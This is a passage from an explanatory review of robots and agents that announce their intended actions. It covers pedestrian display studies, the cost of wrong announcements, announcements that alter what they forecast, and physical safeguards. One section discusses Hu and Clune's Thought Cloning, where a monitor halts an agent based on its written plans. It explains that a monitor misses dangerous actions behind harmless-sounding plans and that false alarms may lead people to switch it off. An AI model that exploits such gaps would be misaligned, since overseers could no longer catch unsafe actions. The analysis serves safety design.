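| Near lane only, instructing the pedestrian | 7.6 s |
| Far lane only, describing the car | 9.5 s |
| Far lane only, instructing the pedestrian | 9.1 s |
| Both lanes, four combinations | 13.4–15.0 s |

Displays in one lane shortened people's wait before stepping into traffic by up to 35%, but displays in both lanes lengthened it by 15% to 29%. The wait was longest when all the cars described their own behaviour. Ye and colleagues interpret longer waits as a sign of greater mental workload, since people had more messages to read and compare. But a longer wait can also be sensible caution, so these times don't show which displays were safer.

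The researchers also looked for crossings in which a display had misled someone. They counted a pedestrian as misled by a yielding car's display if the person's looking time and waiting time for the non-yielding cars were both unusually short. They defined "unusually short" using trials in which the yielding cars had no display.

Most of the misleading signals came from yielding cars in the lane the pedestrian was not dealing with. For example, a car in the far lane might display "Walk" because it was yielding, while cars in the near lane kept coming. Instructions misled people more often than descriptions in these situations, even though participants rated instructions as more useful and satisfying.

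In this example the far car did yield, so its display was correct for that car. The mistake was to apply the message to the whole road. In a workshop with two robots, someone who hears one announce "stopping" could make the same mistake about the other. The announcement would need to make clear which robot was speaking, and the person would still have to check what the other robot was doing.

In a questionnaire, only 38% of participants reported that they understood such displays or had come across them before, but 72% trusted them to improve safety, which suggests that people can trust these displays before they have much experience with them. Ye and colleagues also cite earlier research, by Kaleefathullah and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, as evidence that overly forceful instructions can lead people to cross too early. Overtrust is a problem for announcements in general, because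 a message that usually makes checking unnecessary may discourage people from checking when they need to.

The participants were mostly postgraduate students, and they were in no danger from cars. People facing real traffic might look more carefully, and older pedestrians might need more time to read the displays.

Looking away too soon is not the same as being hit. To test the fourth link without injuring anyone, researchers can count near misses. Ye and colleagues use a measure called post-encroachment time:

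PET = T<sub>2</sub> − T<sub>1</sub>

Here T<sub>1</sub> is the moment the pedestrian leaves the area where the two could collide, and T<sub>2</sub> is the moment the car arrives there. A gap of less than 1.5 seconds counts as a serious conflict, because earlier research found this threshold has the strongest link with crashes. With such a gap, a car travelling at 14.4 km/h would be less than 6 metres away when the pedestrian left its path. Researchers could use the same measure to compare people crossing a robot's path with and without announcements.

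### The cost of wrong announcements

In the Manifestor study, well-learned words reduced the average error in people's guesses by 0.088 units, and badly learned words increased it by 0.086. If a share *p* of an agent's announcements had the first effect and the rest had the second, the average benefit would be

0.088p − 0.086(1 − p)

This is zero when *p* is about 0.49, so by this simple calculation the agent would have to be correct about half the time to do no harm.

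The calculation treats every announcement from the badly trained translator as wrong, so it underestimates the harm a wrong announcement does. For the skilled agent, that translator's words matched the reference translator's 52% of the time. If the user study used that agent and the reference was always right, the correct announcements presumably helped people and offset some of the harm from the wrong ones. Each wrong announcement would then have added about 0.27 units of error, and the agent would have to be right more than about 76% of the time for its announcements to reduce error overall.

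Both calculations assume that people would rely on a mixture of right and wrong announcements as much as participants in the study relied on the consistent ones. If people relied on all announcements half as much, the benefit and the damage would both shrink, but the break-even point would stay the same. That point would fall if people could tell which announcements to ignore, for instance because each one came with a confidence estimate.

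The calculations also assume that equal errors in predicting the landing place matter equally, which isn't true near a robot. A false warning makes someone step back for no reason, but a false reassurance, such as "moving right" from an arm that is about to swing left, may keep someone standing in its path. If a wrong announcement did ten times as much harm per unit of error as a right one prevented, the break-even point in the first calculation would be 91%. A developer therefore needs to know which mistakes an agent makes as well as how many.

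### Announcements that change what they forecast

Participants in the lander studies watched recordings, so the rocket could not respond to them. Forecasting is harder for a robot that shares a room with people, because anyone who reacts to its announcement changes the situation it was forecasting.

The predictor in Instruction-based Behavior Explanation (IBE) takes no account of other people's actions. With a person in the room, the next state also depends on what the person does:

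s<sub>t+1</sub> = T(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, h<sub>t</sub>(m))

Here h<sub>t</sub> is the person's action, which depends on the announcement, *m*. The program therefore has to predict how the person will respond to an announcement before it can determine whether the announcement will be true.

Sometimes an agent cannot make a true announcement, because people's response to it changes what the agent does. Suppose a robot always goes to whichever of two workbenches is free, and a colleague always goes to the bench it announces, ready to hand it a part. Whichever bench the robot announces, the colleague occupies it and the robot goes to the other. Every announcement would be wrong, even if the robot could perfectly predict what it would do in an empty room.

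A developer could solve this by making the robot keep to the announced movement unless it becomes unsafe, such as when someone steps in front of the robot. For a learned policy, the developer could include the latest announcement in the state and reward the agent for doing what it announced.

People's reactions can also make an announcement come true. *Visual Proactivity* (2026) reports a robot handover experiment in which the robot did not speak, but visual feedback led participants to align their decisions with its intended actions. The feedback also improved efficiency, predictability and satisfaction. The paper's conclusions concern the visual feedback, not how the robot's controller was made, and leave long-term effects on trust and collaboration to future studies.

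The influence of announcements on people is useful when the robot has a good plan, since two partners who choose the same plan don't get in each other's way. If the plan is bad, people may follow it anyway. This influence also makes accuracy harder to measure, because an agent's announcements may come true more often as people adapt to them, even if its forecasts are no better.

A useful warning can look false because someone acted on it. For example, a robot might announce that it is about to drive through a doorway, and a worker who hears this might hurry through first, causing the robot to stop. The record of the robot's movements would not match the announcement, even though the announcement may have been an accurate forecast when the robot made it. Researchers could check this by simulating what the robot would have done if nobody had heard the announcement.

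### Halting an agent because of its plan

If an agent writes down its plan, a program can read the plan and stop the agent before it does something dangerous. The warning can then work even if no person hears, understands and reacts to it in time.

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, built an agent that makes this possible. One part of its network writes a sentence about what to do next, based on the task, what the agent has observed and its earlier sentences. Another part chooses an action based on the newest sentence, the task and the observations. As in *Do What You Say*, training minimises a weighted sum of a text loss and an action loss. Hu and Clune give the text loss twice the weight of the action loss.

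The agent learned by imitation instead of reward, from a million demonstrations in BabyAI, the grid game of finding objects. A hand-coded program solved each task, and rules translated the program's internal steps into sentences from a predefined vocabulary, such as "open red door to explore". To make the data more like recordings of people, the researchers occasionally inserted a random sentence followed by a few random actions.

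Hu and Clune report that intervening based on the agent's sentences could stop unsafe behaviour almost perfectly before it happened. To illustrate how this might work elsewhere, they imagine a monitor stopping a driverless car that plans to run a red light to save time.

The experiment's conditions suited this kind of monitoring. Apart from the added noise, each sentence in the training data described what the solver was doing, and a sentence such as "open red door" clearly names the coming action. But a real robot's plan to "pick up the cup" doesn't reveal that its arm will pass close to someone's face, so a monitor that reads only the plan would let this movement through.

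Halting also requires the text to reveal the dangerous actions, and it can fail to do so even when plans and actions usually match. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 tasks, 20 of them dangerously, and its text matches its behaviour in all but 10. Its agreement is 99%, but if those 10 are all dangerous tasks with harmless-sounding plans, the monitor misses half of the dangerous tasks.

Text that wrongly describes danger causes unnecessary stops. If the text revealed 19 of the 20 dangerous actions but also described danger in 5% of the 980 safe tasks, the monitor would stop the agent 68 times, and only 19 of those stops would be justified. People who saw so many false alarms might switch the monitor off.

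Halting an agent based on its stated plan works only if its actions match that plan. The actions don't have to depend on the plan, though halting would be more reliable in unfamiliar situations if they did. Hu and Clune's design doesn't guarantee that they do, because the part that chooses actions also receives the observations and could learn to rely on them instead of the plan.

Stopping an agent is not always safe either. In a grid game, nothing changes while the agent stands still, but a lander that shuts off its engines falls, and a robot that freezes while lifting a patient leaves the patient suspended. A developer who uses stated plans to decide when to halt an agent also has to give it something safe to do next.

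### Protection that needs no announcement

Engineers can protect people from an unpredictable robot by limiting its speed, keeping it at a distance and making it stop when someone comes too close. The distance a robot needs to stop is

d = vt + v² / 2a

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the time its sensors and brakes take to respond, and *a* is how quickly it slows down. For example, a robot moving at 1 metre per second that responds in 0.1 seconds and slows by 2 metres per second every second stops within 0.35 metres. The person in the speech example had not even begun to react after 2.5 metres.

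These measures work even when a person is wearing headphones, doesn't speak the robot's language or isn't paying attention. They don't require the agent to have learned the right meaning for "left", and they bypass most of the four links. But they depend on reliable sensors and brakes, and enough room to stop. For a robot arm in a factory, they are a better first line of defence than any announcement.

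The case for announcements is stronger if they are meant to help with coordination as well as safety. A robot that stops whenever someone approaches may be safe but get very little done. If it announces that it is going to the left-hand bench, a colleague can use the right-hand one, and neither has to stop. Fukuchi and colleagues gave both reasons for announcements in 2017.

*Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) builds on its researchers' earlier work with factory robots, which combined short-term predictions of people's movements with control methods that keep the robot's path safe. The paper reports that this greatly improves physical safety but is not enough for people and robots to work together well, because people also need to understand the robot's intentions and adapt to them. It proposes smoother, more predictable motion,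 so its argument supports making intentions clear but doesn't show that words are the best way to do it.

Announcements and physical safeguards can work together as long as the safeguards don't depend on the announcements. If an engineer lets a robot work faster or closer to people because it announces its movements, a misheard phrase can cause an injury that the old speed limit or distance would have prevented.
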